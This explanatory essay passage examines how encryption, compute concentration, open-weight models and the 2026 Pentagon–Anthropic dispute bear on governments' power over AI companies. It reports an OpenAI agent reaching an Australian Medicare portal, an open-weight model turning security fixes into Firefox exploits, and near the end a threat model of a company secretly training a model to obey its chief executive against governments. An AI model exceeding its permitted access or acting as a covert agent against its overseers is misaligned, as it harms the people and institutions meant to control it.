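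- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that could have made messaging services scan private messages for images of child abuse, even on encrypted services. In November 2025 the member governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, which they then had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The Commission also planned to publish a roadmap in 2026 on giving police lawful access to encrypted data.
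- **Russia:** The government restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025 and promoted a state-backed alternative, Max. In February 2026 it moved to block WhatsApp completely.

Governments also have reasons to want strong encryption, because foreign spies may be able to use weaknesses built for domestic police. After Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, including systems used for police wiretaps, American cybersecurity officials advised the public in December 2024 to use encrypted messaging.

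Governments have lost much of their control over information, since they can't keep strong encryption from the public or count on reading what they intercept. They still control the territory where the users and owners of online services live. Barlow accepted this in 1996, when he wrote that the citizens of cyberspace would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, when he landed near Paris, as part of an investigation into crimes on the app. The following month, Telegram said it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules.

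## Would open access to AI favour those who already hold power?

An ordinary phone can run encryption as strong as an army's. AI needs far more hardware. Companies train the leading models on tens of thousands of specialised chips and need still more to serve their customers. Bostrom argued in 2017 that this need for hardware could determine who gains when developers share their research.

### Bostrom's argument

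Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing code and publishing algorithms and ideas as promptly as practicable. If every developer can use the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their data and their compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Compute was fairly widely distributed around the world, money could buy it, and governments could partly control it. A breakthrough in algorithms depends more on luck, and one laboratory might make it and keep it secret. Bostrom thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a critical discovery than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's compute. With openness, the distribution of influence after advanced AI would therefore resemble the distribution before it.

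Suppose two governments own 60 and 30 of the world's 100 units of compute, a rich company owns 9 and a laboratory owns 1. The laboratory discovers a method that makes its chips 200 times as effective. If it keeps the method secret, its single unit does about twice as much work as the other 99 together. If it publishes the method, everyone's chips improve equally, so the laboratory's share of the total computing power falls back to 1%.

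Bostrom said that people might favour this outcome if they would rather have AI controlled by existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to their present wealth and power, than by a group that happened to succeed at AI. He didn't claim that the outcome would be good. He was less sure about data, because some important datasets were public and others were not, and nobody knew which kind would matter most.

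Elon Musk, one of the founders of OpenAI, wanted openness for a different reason. Bostrom quotes him as saying in 2015 that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group has superior powers. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. But people can still be unequal without a monopoly. In the example, publishing ends the laboratory's dominance, but a government with 60 units of compute still has 60% of the total, and someone with no chips must rent some to use the method.

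Bostrom also doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Open development might lead companies to build on the same code, so all their systems could share the same dangerous flaw. He suggested that without a state strong enough to enforce the law on these systems, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever stronger power they expected to win.

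### How openness could help small groups

Bostrom also described how openness can instead help small research groups. When developers share nothing, each has to make every discovery itself, which gives large groups a more than proportional advantage. Sharing everything reduces that advantage, because a small group then needs to add only the last missing idea.

He illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year, and an AI requires k ideas. A group of n researchers working for y years then finds all of them with probability:

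(1 − e^(−rny))^k

If ideas are rare, the chance of success is roughly (rny)^k. A group with ten times as many people is then about ten times as likely to succeed when one idea is missing, and about 100 times as likely when two are missing.

Suppose one project with 1,000 researchers competes against 100 teams of 10. If a group's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its size, the large project wins 99% of the time and each small team has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the chance is proportional to size itself, the large project wins only 50% of the time, and one of the small teams wins otherwise. The large project is still by far the most likely single winner, but each small team's chance has risen to 1 in 200.

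That team would also need enough hardware to use its idea. Bostrom was thinking of a "hardware overhang", where the world already has enough compute for very advanced AI but nobody yet knows how to build it. Whoever finds the missing idea could then use it quickly.

He concluded that the net effect of openness on existing powers was ambiguous. He assumed that large groups, such as big companies and national projects, are more likely than small ones to represent existing powers or to answer to them. Openness favours those powers if the main constraint is hardware and small groups if it is ideas, and he thought it was unclear which would be scarcer.

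What developers are open about also matters. Bostrom thought that openness about plans and capabilities would make government control more likely, while openness about code might make a government less likely to seize a project. A government would presumably gain less by seizing a laboratory if everyone else already had its code.

### Who owns the compute?

Bostrom's premise that compute is "fairly widely distributed" no longer fits the evidence well. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 large AI systems and compared their owners and locations over six years:

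| Share of AI supercomputer performance | Start of 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | about 70% | about 75% |
| In China | about 20% | about 15% |
| Private owners | under 40% | about 80% |
| Governments and universities | about 60% | about 15% |

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single large system could change these figures noticeably. But governments publish more about their systems than companies do, so the true private share may be even higher.

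In June 2023, the US government still had the leading system, built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with hardware worth about $600 million. By March 2025, the leading system was Colossus, owned by Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips worth about $7 billion. If the trend continues, the leading system in 2030 will need about $200 billion worth of hardware, which few governments could afford, and as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce.

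Epoch AI, a research institute, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. This supports Bostrom's claim that one company is unlikely to control most of the supply, although five companies, all from the US, together do.

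AI compute is more concentrated than economic output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and has three-quarters of the AI compute in Pilz's data. China's share of compute is close to its share of output. All other countries together produce more than half of the output but have about a tenth of the compute.

Governments with enough money can't always buy chips, either. China could afford many more of the best chips, but American export controls stop it from importing them legally. France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have begun to build their own AI infrastructure, but Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could cut off their chip supply if their projects threatened its dominance. The premise that governments can partly control compute has therefore held up, but mainly for the American government.

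Even its control is incomplete. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap consistent with smuggling.

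### Do the companies count as existing powers?

These figures support Bostrom if Google and Amazon count as existing powers. Both were already among the world's richest companies in 2017, so their share of compute is an example of existing wealth becoming influence over AI. But they are not governments, and their directors are not the elites who act through governments. Those who were already wealthy have therefore kept their position better than those who already held political power.

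Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the best-known models, rent rather than own nearly all their compute, mostly from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). All of China had only about 2 million, if the middle estimate of smuggling is right.

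Bostrom thought openness would make it less likely that new organisations become powerful by being good at AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. If these laboratories had to publish all their methods, Google and Microsoft could use the methods on chips they already own, while the laboratories would still have to rent chips. Openness about algorithms would therefore probably shift power from the laboratories to the cloud companies. Governments would gain less, because they own little of the hardware.

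Governments have other advantages. Chesterman (2026) writes in the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states still have great power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. But a few companies make many of the decisions about which advanced systems to build, how fast to build them, what safeguards to use and when to release them. In the terms used here, the companies control those decisions unless a government overrules them.

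### How far behind are open models?

Developers have not tried full openness, but some release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This gives people less than Bostrom's kind of openness would, because they get the finished model but not necessarily the data and methods they would need to train the next one.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the dates when open and closed models reached a given score. Other measurements cover particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the delay that the UK's AI Security Institute measured in cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more recent results.

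| What was compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber capability, August 2026 (UK institute, reported by Semafor) | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

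The first two rows don't show that the delay is growing, because they differ by only one month and cover different sets of models. But the delay looks longer for cyber capability than for general capability. General tests may therefore understate how far open models trail the best closed ones in the skills that governments worry about most.

A delay of a few months can matter a great deal to two armies racing to find flaws in each other's systems, but much less to a criminal who needs only a model that is good enough. Programmers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker who reads the code can work out the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Better closed models existed, but users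 who had not yet received the update were still vulnerable.

Openness has also done little so far to change which country leads. Since 2023, every model that set a new record on the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

### Why the largest investors stay ahead

A capability can spread widely while the leader keeps its lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this by separating two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance, so the largest investors can reach levels that nobody has reached before.

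Costs fall because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Training a program to classify images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017, but only $5 by 2021.

Suppose a company spends 100 units of money on training, a start-up spends 10 and a hobbyist spends 1. Each unit of money buys one unit of effective compute at first, and that amount doubles every year. The company can reach a capability that needs 200 units of effective compute after one year, the start-up after a little more than four years and the hobbyist after nearly eight. By the time the start-up reaches it, the company has 2,000 units of effective compute and may have found several capabilities that the start-up lacks. If the company also doubles its spending every year, it has 40,000 units by then.

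Companies have quickly increased their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Capital spending by the large cloud and technology companies is on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The lead disappears if there is a ceiling beyond which better performance has no practical use. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on them now gains almost nothing. Face recognition may be close to such a ceiling for many purposes, since Pilz and colleagues cite error rates as low as one in a thousand. A poor government's police may then identify protesters nearly as well as a rich government's can, and citizens would lose out, as in the Northmark example.

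Even a small lead can be very valuable when all that matters is being better than an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. War can be similar when battles are decisive.

Later data show both effects, but poorer developers have caught up faster than this simple model would suggest. Epoch AI lists these estimates of the calculations used in training:

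| Model | Released | Training calculations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 × 10²⁴ | 126 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 × 10²⁴ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 needed about a quarter as many training calculations as GPT-4 and scored far higher. It nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the calculations. Algorithms for recognising images once improved fast enough to halve the calculations needed every nine months. At that rate, an elevenfold saving would have taken more than two and a half years.

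The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap. Training calculations also leave out the experiments done before the final training run, and those experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Moonshot may have saved compute by learning from others' discoveries or from the output of stronger models. If so, followers can catch up with less compute as long as somebody else makes the advances first. Hardware would then limit a developer's ability to match the leader less than Bostrom's argument assumes, but it would still limit its ability to get ahead.

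Leading developers can respond by publishing less, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Bostrom foresaw that a developer's promise to share the benefits of advanced AI would not be believable if it could stop being open whenever it liked.

### Could volunteers pool their chips?

If compute is the scarce resource, people who own a few chips each might combine them. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several data centres, from decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute chips and nobody is in charge.

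Both use the same basic method. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the groups periodically combine what their copies have learned. This used to require very fast connections, because the groups had to exchange updates constantly. Newer algorithms reduce the communication by up to a factor of 500, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough. The groups that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

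By mid-2025, start-ups had used chips spread across continents to train models with about 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models did worse on tests than other models of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI lists among the leading Chinese models of 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware. Folding@Home, a project that simulates proteins on people's home computers, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. But many of those processors would be much less useful for training AI, which is a different kind of work, and OpenAI alone now uses the equivalent of well over a million top-grade chips.

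The largest companies can use the same algorithms. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several data centres, which helps when no single site can get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead and compute to remain as important as before.

Decentralised training could still weaken governments' control over AI. Someone could split a large training run between several cloud companies so that each part was too small to attract regulators' attention. A network with no central organiser would be even harder to stop, because there would be no single operator to shut down. Courts could close Napster but not BitTorrent for the same reason. No training network had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, although some start-ups were aiming to build one.

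### Governments, companies and small groups

Openness does not seem to favour governments over companies, because governments lack most of the hardware they would need to benefit from it. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' leading systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year between 2019 and 2025, compared with 1.9 times for public ones, so governments fell further behind. Governments can rent compute from the companies, but the companies still control it. The claim that open access favours existing power holders therefore fails for governments, because it assumes that power holders have most of the other resources needed to benefit from AI. Governments may still be able to compel the companies by law, but that power does not depend on openness.

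Open models protect most states outside the United States and China from suddenly losing access to AI. A foreign company can close a customer's account, but it cannot take back a model that a government has downloaded and can run on its own machines. Small countries could still fall behind later, because they depend on other countries for chips and on foreign companies for the next model. They also have little say over the rules for AI. Chesterman cites a United Nations estimate from 2024 that only the seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states took part in none.

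China's position is mixed. Its companies have made some of the strongest open-weight models, which give foreign users an alternative to American ones. But if every developer published its algorithms, China would gain access to American ideas and could no longer use secret ideas of its own to make up for its shortage of chips. The United States would keep the largest share of compute and its influence over who can buy more. Bostrom's prediction fits the American government better than any other, if that government can direct the companies on its territory.

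Open access to AI gives small groups much more capability than they had before. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year or less earlier. However, a group with one such card can run only a few copies of a model, while a cloud company can run an enormous number. When power depends on how much work the models do, each side gains in proportion to the resources it already has, so the ranking stays the same. The gains are closer to equal when a single success is enough, as in an attack on one unprotected network, but this makes small groups more dangerous without helping them govern.

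A small, rich organisation could afford to train a strong model from scratch, but most people could not. At Colossus's average hardware price, 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $35 million. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could do all of Kimi K2.5's training calculations in about five and a half months. The organisation would also need engineers, data and compute for experiments, and by the time it finished, the leading developers would have better models.

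There is little sign yet that a small team has found the last idea needed for powerful AI. All the record-setting models since 2023 have come from American developers, and the leading ones use vast amounts of compute. But a discovery could still suddenly make much less compute sufficient. The stock of chips that such a team might rent keeps growing, and Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories probably don't use most of it. If the team kept its idea secret, other developers' openness would have helped it gain a lead that nobody could immediately copy.

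## Can governments compel the companies that build advanced AI?

Governments own little of the hardware behind the leading AI models, but the companies that train those models have offices, staff and bank accounts on some government's territory. The United States tested how much leverage this gives in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to drop two restrictions on military use. The Pentagon shut the company out of defence work, but Anthropic kept the restrictions.

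### A dispute over two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, where a machine kills without a person making the decision. These restrictions were in force when the Pentagon gave the company top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

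In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for the right to put its AI model, Claude, to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. If he was right that the law had not anticipated such surveillance, a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans much from it.

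On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either dangerous or essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

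The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered the cloud companies that work for the military and also rent chips to Anthropic, so it could have crippled the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and the notice arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said "we are very close here".

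Within about a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had obeyed and cut off their employees' access. The argument for government leverage depends on officials carrying out such orders, as they did here, and on courts not stopping them.

### Two laws and two rulings

One of the two laws, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, threw out the designation under that law, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic could not see, alter or switch off a model once it was running on Pentagon systems.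 Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives didn't matter, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. Anthropic said it couldn't switch Claude off remotely. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train.

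Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that is open about its restrictions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On the National Law Review's reading, the ruling could even apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

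The government argues that commanders need to know a system will work in battle. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The government also makes a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Michael said his doubts grew when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

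Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto over the armed forces, because a supplier that refuses two kinds of work has a veto only if the customer can't go elsewhere. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

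On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and a former CIA director was among those who supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

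### What the government could and could not force

The government was able to stop buying Claude and make its contractors stop using it for military work. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars. Even this took months, because the Pentagon already relied on Claude. In March, officials ordered Claude removed within 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. In the meantime, the military used Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

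The government did not get Anthropic to accept the contract term, and it never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. It also did not cut the company off from the rest of the economy. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Michael said on television the next day that the company was still "definitely" a risk.

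Other parts of the government wanted to keep working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The administration is unlikely to have done this if it thought Anthropic might sabotage its own products. The designation was probably mainly a way to win a dispute over who sets the terms.

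The Pentagon may have won that dispute as far as other AI companies are concerned. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and other suppliers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses. While the Pentagon used Claude, a contract prohibited it from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans. After it switched suppliers, protection against that use of AI depended on the new contracts and on laws that Amodei considered out of date. It is odd to rely on a private company to protect civil liberties, and the company can change its mind, but Congress had not put an equivalent protection into law.

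### Thompson's argument that a company must submit or be broken

A few days after the break, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in an essay, the core of which the blogger Gruber (2026) reproduced, that the government could not tolerate Anthropic's position for long. Thompson started from Amodei's own comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. He wrote that international law depends on power, and that a few weapons are powerful enough to limit what the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI becomes that powerful, he argued, a company that keeps the final say over its use is building a possible rival to the American military. Either the company then accepts a subordinate position and leaves the decisions to Congress and the president, or the government destroys it or removes its chief executive.

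Thompson acknowledged that current AI systems are nowhere near this powerful. His argument is about where they are heading, and it resembles models of preventive war.

Readers disagreed sharply about it. The journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against government by corporations. But Gruber also complained that Congress was absent from the affair. That absence matters because obeying a law passed by Congress is different from submitting to whatever an official demands by Friday afternoon.

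Dean Ball's criticism carried some weight with conservatives because he had recently worked for the same administration. He was the main staff author of its AI Action Plan, according to the Hoover Institution. Ball saw Hegseth's announcement as an attempt to destroy a company for refusing to do business on the government's terms, and thought protection from such treatment was part of what distinguished America from China. Under his alternative, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), the government would supervise AI laboratories as it supervises banks, by regulating the company rather than each product. In an emergency, it could use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to compute. He opposed state ownership because he thought it would make other countries stop trusting American AI and might eventually lead to tyranny.

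A large bank can wreck an economy, yet governments usually inspect and license banks without destroying or running them, so Thompson's two options are not the only ones. But supervision works only while the government can enforce it, and Thompson worries that an AI company might outgrow the government's power to do so. The disagreement is therefore about whether regulators would notice in time that a company was outgrowing their power.

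Thompson's argument also applies to other AI companies. If AI is going to rival nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Google are as dangerous as Anthropic, whatever contracts they have signed, because a contract about today's models doesn't give the Pentagon control over what a company builds next. A government that accepted the argument would need power over the whole industry.

### The legal powers

| Power | Legal basis | Use so far |
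|---|---|---|
| Priority orders and demands for information | US Defense Production Act, 1950 | In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report safety tests. Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Export licences for chips | US Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Limits on sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 |
| Government shareholdings | Agreement with the company, often tied to subsidies | The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 |
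| Inspection, fines and withdrawal of models | EU AI Act, 2024 | The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 |
| Security reviews and registration | China's rules on generative AI, 2023 | Companies must pass a review before offering chatbots to the public |

The Defense Production Act comes closest to compulsion. It lets the president make a company put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. In 2020, Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators. An order to deliver the existing Claude to the Pentagon first would fit the act fairly well. It is unclear whether the act covers an order to retrain Claude without its restrictions, since that would require engineers to create a product the company does not want to make. The engineers could also resign. Because the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the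 steel mills, a president would probably need authorization from Congress to take over the whole company.

Export controls can slow China's AI development, but they don't regulate how American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic behave at home. They also let the US government extract money from chipmakers. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences.

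A shareholding of any size can give a government much or little control. The American government owns shares in Intel but has no seat on its board, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor bought only 1% of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's leverage comes from the size of the European market. It can't stop a Californian company from training a model or make the company sell it to a European army. If a company left the market rather than comply, Europeans would lose access to its model.

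China's government has more direct control over its companies than the United States or the EU has over theirs. A 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation to assist the state's intelligence work, and company founders remember that the authorities halted Ant Group's share offering in 2020 after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators. No Chinese company could spend months suing the defence ministry over a contract while selling shares to the public. But the government can't recall the open-weight models that Chinese companies have released.

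### An accord and two task forces

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

On 4 October Trump named a head for a new Super Intelligence Force, which has until around the start of February 2027, 120 days, to report. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force. Open-weight models have recently taken about 120 days to match the best closed ones, so by the time the Force reports, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as the best ones that existed when it started.

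The accord relies on promises the government can't enforce and leaves the companies running their own controls, which suggests that the government is unsure of its power over them. The task forces also suggest that officials are still working out what to do. The accord could still be a sign of the government's strength, since six rivals came to the White House together, including one that the Pentagon was calling a security risk, presumably because they feared something worse if they stayed away.

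This administration has generally opposed strict regulation, so the accord reflects a preference for relying on the companies more than an inability to compel them. When the administration badly wanted something from Anthropic, it went from an ultimatum to a government-wide ban in three days.

### What gives the companies leverage

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because OpenAI and others were willing to take its place. If all the leading companies had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the restrictions, use worse models or try to compel the companies. Competition between the companies therefore gives the government much of its power over each of them.

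Economic dependence on a company grows with the number of people who own its shares. When Michael attacked Anthropic on television, its shares were falling towards the price the public had just paid, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon complained about the timing. Officials may find it harder to break a company when millions of savers would lose money, though one complaint doesn't show that share prices will restrain a government.

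The companies also spend money on politics, though not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that wants stronger rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation of all the leading American AI companies, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. At least one company has therefore been asking the government to use more power than the government wants to use.

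A government can replace a single supplier more easily than it can replace expertise. The Pentagon has some expertise of its own, since it tests each new version of Claude without Anthropic's supervision before using it, but it doesn't train such models itself. Anthropic's knowledge is also limited, because it can't see what the military asks Claude to do.

Governments may also not know what a company's systems have done. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only after a delay. A company may need time to work out what its agent has done, so the delay doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the incident. But until somebody told them, Australian officials could not use their legal powers to respond, however strong those powers were.

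### Would this work with far more capable AI?

The Anthropic dispute is a poor test of whether a government can subdue a real challenger. Anthropic had no armed force and was not trying to govern anyone. It responded with lawsuits and offered to help its customer leave. The case does show that a government may act against a company long before the company could threaten it by force, and that different parts of the government may want different things.

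Far more capable systems could make it harder or easier for governments to compel the companies that build them. Suppose one company's model were so far ahead that an army using it would lose to no army using the second-best model. Banning the company would then hurt the government more than the company, and the company could demand a great deal in return for the next version. But the government would also have a much stronger reason to seize the company, and Congress might quickly give it the power to do so.

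A government that seized an AI company would get the chips, the buildings and the current model. To train the next model, it would still need many of the people who built the current one, and they might refuse to work for it or disagree about whom to obey. Soldiers could guard the data centre but could not tell whether the engineers inside were doing what the government had asked.

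## How could a government lose control while it still commands the army?

Governments have usually lost control when their armies were defeated, changed sides or went home. With advanced AI, a government might lose control even if none of this happens. A company could become too powerful to attack, somebody else could control the army's machines, or ministers could find themselves approving decisions they no longer understand. These arguments mostly concern systems far more capable than today's, so there is little direct evidence for or against them.

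### A lead of a few months

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, he thought the answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves once it approaches human ability. In some of the historical cases he considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Rivals therefore have time to catch up if the improvement takes decades, but if it takes weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else has begun.

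Suppose one company is four months ahead of its rivals. If AI doubles in capability every year, the company's AI is about 26% more capable than theirs. If AI takes over the research and capability starts doubling every month, the same four-month lead makes it 16 times as capable. The rivals improve just as fast and will reach the leader's present level in four months, but by then the leader will still be 16 times as capable as they are.

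The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra applied this reasoning to governments in *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. She compares AI to cars, which the police need because criminals have them. As AI gets better at finding software flaws, committing fraud and steering drones, governments will need AI to defend against it. While several companies sell similar systems, a government can choose between them. But if one company's model becomes far better than the rest, people might have to rely entirely on that model to protect them from it.

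The company could then sell the government a model it had trained to obey its chief executive, which Cotra compares to having foreign double agents run the government. Or it could keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

### Would the government notice?

Bostrom thought governments would probably intervene if they saw the danger coming, in a passage that *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes at length. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anybody believed superintelligence was near. Once prestigious scientists believed it, Bostrom wrote, the agencies would probably start watching the field, and a government could promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. Watching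 a few rich projects would be fairly easy, but stopping all the others would be harder because AI research required only a personal computer.

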